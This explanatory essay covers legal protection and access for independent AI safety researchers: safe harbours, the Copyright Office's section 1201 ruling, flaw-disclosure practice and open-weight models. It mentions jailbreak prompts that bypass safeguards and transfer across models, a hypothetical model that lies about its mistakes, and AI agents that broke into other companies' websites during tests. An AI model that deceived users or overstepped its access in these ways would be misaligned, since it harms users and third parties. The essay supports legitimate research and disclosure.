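In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for reporting flaws, published a Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a set of terms that any developer could adopt to authorise testing and offer researchers legal protection (HackerOne, 2026). Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that the framework builds on the Justice Department's policy and on the company's earlier terms for security research. Researchers get this protection only from organisations that adopt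 the framework.

Guidance on the earlier terms in HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* excludes extortion and advises researchers to ask about borderline conduct before they start. If the two sides disagree about whether the research was in good faith, the guidance tells them to consult common practice in security research. This test works less well for AI safety, where researchers disagree about what common practice is.

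Developers' researcher programmes can help cover the cost of research. OpenAI's programme gave researchers subsidised credits in 2024, but Longpre and colleagues found that such programmes often didn't notify rejected applicants. Researchers also had a strong impression that knowing an OpenAI employee helped. Credits pay for queries, but researchers still need the developer's permission to run tests that its rules forbid.

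OpenAI said in its publication policy that outsiders should be able to evaluate its models and find their weaknesses. Researchers emailed the company to ask whether its usage policy had exemptions for research, and got no reply.

By 2026 OpenAI had a much larger vetting operation in Daybreak, but that programme is for people who defend software, so it doesn't suit a university group studying deception well. OpenAI also invites good-faith hackers to report vulnerabilities and rewards some of them. The European code of practice, which provides for free access after a release, may do more for academics, and a rejected group could at least check whether it had met the published criteria.

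### The copyright exemption

Every three years the US Copyright Office considers exemptions from section 1201. For the 2024 round, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for one covering research into bias in generative AI, and supporters asked to extend it to other harmful outputs. The Hacking Policy Council (2024), which campaigns for legal protection for security research, and a group of academics cited an open letter in which more than 350 AI researchers and professionals described a fear of legal action. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote to stress the value of such research. NTIA, the federal agency the Office must consult, also supported the researchers.

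Opponents, including organisations that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs, replied that terms of service were stopping the research, and that a copyright exemption couldn't change a contract. The U.S. Copyright Office agreed in its *2024 Section 1201 Registers Recommendation*. It accepted that the research was important and probably didn't infringe copyright, but found that researchers who use prompts to bypass a model's safeguards were unlikely to be breaking section 1201. This was partly because they type into a website while the model stays on the developer's servers, so it wasn't clear that they ever reached a copyrighted program. Even with an exemption, the developer could close their accounts.

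Longpre and colleagues had observed in their own paper that researchers liked Meta's open models because nobody could suspend them for testing a model on their own computers. The Office took this to suggest that the obstacle was the developer's control of its platform.

The final rule of October 2024 denied the petition. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) quotes Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office saying the denial was "not a statement by us regarding the underlying policy". In *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy welcomed the reasoning because it implied that common research techniques don't violate section 1201. That reasoning is useful to a researcher who receives a legal threat, but it is weaker than an exemption because the Office was describing a thin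 record and a court could disagree about a particular technique.

Car owners did better in the same round, gaining an exemption to access their vehicles' operational data, including diagnostics and telematics, according to the law firm Finnegan. In its letter to the Office, NTIA (2024) had complained about both companies that hinder independent repair and companies that resist research into their products' flaws. But legal permission to break a digital lock would not have helped the university group much, because the group doesn't have the model, whereas a car owner already has the car.

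The denial still stands in December 2026, though the Office had invited AI researchers to come back if they could show that section 1201 itself was obstructing them. The next round is under way. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), supporters of new exemptions have until 7 December to submit evidence, and opponents have until 22 February 2027. The Office intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, so the exemption for good-faith security research would probably last until October 2030. *Policy Pulse* reports that four petitioners asked to renew that exemption.

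### Reporting a flaw

Suppose the university group finds a way to start a conversation that makes the model lie about its own mistakes. Longpre and colleagues found no settled practice on whether to warn the developer first or publish the prompts, and the chance of any reply varied greatly between companies. Existing safe harbours mostly covered traditional security problems, such as account break-ins. The paper proposes extending protection to research on any behaviour that a developer's usage policy forbids. A disclosure programme with the same scope would accept the group's report.

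A report about a model needs some details that a report about ordinary software may not, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. One transcript proves that the model can lie, but not that it often does. A standard report could ask for:

- the model's version, the date and any settings the tester chose;
- the exact prompts, with the number of attempts and the number that worked;
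- the rule or public claim that the behaviour contradicts;
- the harm it could cause, and to whom;
- any other models the tester tried;
- the date on which the tester plans to publish.

The question about other models matters because one attack can work on several companies' products. For example, attacks developed on an open model also worked on GPT-4 and Claude 2. If the group warns only one developer and publishes once that developer has fixed the problem, it exposes users of other products that are still vulnerable.

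A neutral coordinator could send the report to every affected developer and set one publication date, but some developers would probably not fix the flaw in time. If five developers each have an 80% chance of fixing it within 90 days, independently of one another, the chance that all five finish in time is 33% (0.8^5). Waiting for the slowest could keep the public uninformed for a long time. The coordinator could instead publish the finding on the agreed date and hold back the working prompts until more of the developers have fixed the flaw.

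### Open-weight models as a substitute

The group could avoid accounts by downloading an open-weight model. It could then read every activation, fine-tune as many copies as it liked and keep the same version for years. Open models still come with licences. Llama 2's licence, for example, ended a user's rights if they used the model's outputs in an intellectual property lawsuit. The largest open models, such as GLM-5.1, can also be expensive to run.

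Open models are excellent for developing a method, but testing them can't settle a claim about a closed model. Suppose a research group finds 50 prompts that make an open model lie and tries them on the closed one. If the closed model also lies, the group has direct evidence against the developer's claim, which anyone with an account can check. If it answers honestly, the group has learned very little, because the two models were trained differently and may lie in different situations.

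The group can't transfer its lie detector even that far, because the detector needs activations that the developer doesn't share. But results from an open model would improve the group's next application for access. It could tell the developer which layer it wants, how many transcripts it needs and how often the detector raises false alarms. These details would make the request easier to judge and harder to dismiss as a search without a clear purpose.

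### Whether safe harbours help attackers

Developers have reason to worry that anyone they catch misusing a model will claim to be a researcher. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer flags 10,000 accounts in a month and 100 belong to real researchers. If half of the other 9,900 users also claim to be researchers and the developer believes them all, it spares 5,050 accounts, about 2% of which belong to researchers. If the developer instead requires registration, and approves 80% of the researchers and 1% of the impostors, it spares about 130 accounts, about 62% of which belong to researchers.

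Identity checks would thus reduce the number of impostors from almost 5,000 to about 50. Those 50 would gain only more time before losing their accounts. A safe harbour doesn't require the developer to remove any filters, so they would be attacking the same model that every other customer uses.

Longpre and colleagues argue that a safe harbour would not encourage misuse, because anyone who breaks its rules loses its protection. This argument is persuasive for a promise not to sue, since a court can examine the researcher's conduct later. It is less persuasive for a promise not to suspend accounts, because suspension can stop an attack in progress. The developer should therefore be able to pause an account immediately if the outputs look dangerous, provided that someone reviews the decision within days. Longpre and colleagues concede that the trade-off needs more evidence.

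Publication carries a different risk, because criminals can read research too. A 90-day delay gives the developer time to fix the problem first, but it may not be long enough if the model must be retrained. The developer of an open-weight model also can't fix copies that people have already downloaded. Researchers can also limit what they reveal. In studies that the U.S. Copyright Office reviewed, some researchers withheld the models' harmful outputs, and others abbreviated them or showed only a few examples. The university group could report how often the model lied and share the exact prompts privately with others who wanted to repeat the test.

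Any delay in publishing a finding needs a time limit, or a developer could suppress the finding by never fixing the problem. Some findings need no delay because an attacker gains nothing from them, such as the finding that a model scores two groups of loan applicants differently.

Limits on what a safe harbour covers work best when they protect other people. A developer can authorise tests of its own systems, but it can't give permission on behalf of a company whose website a researcher's AI agent breaks into. After two professional evaluators lost control of such tests in August 2026, a general safe harbour could reasonably exclude agents with open internet access. Limits on subject matter are more questionable, because a developer could use them to exclude research that would embarrass it. The 2024 proposal would bar developers from restricting research merely because it goes against their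 interests. The university group only wants to know whether a model lies in conversation, so a safe harbour could cover its work without putting anyone else's systems at risk.
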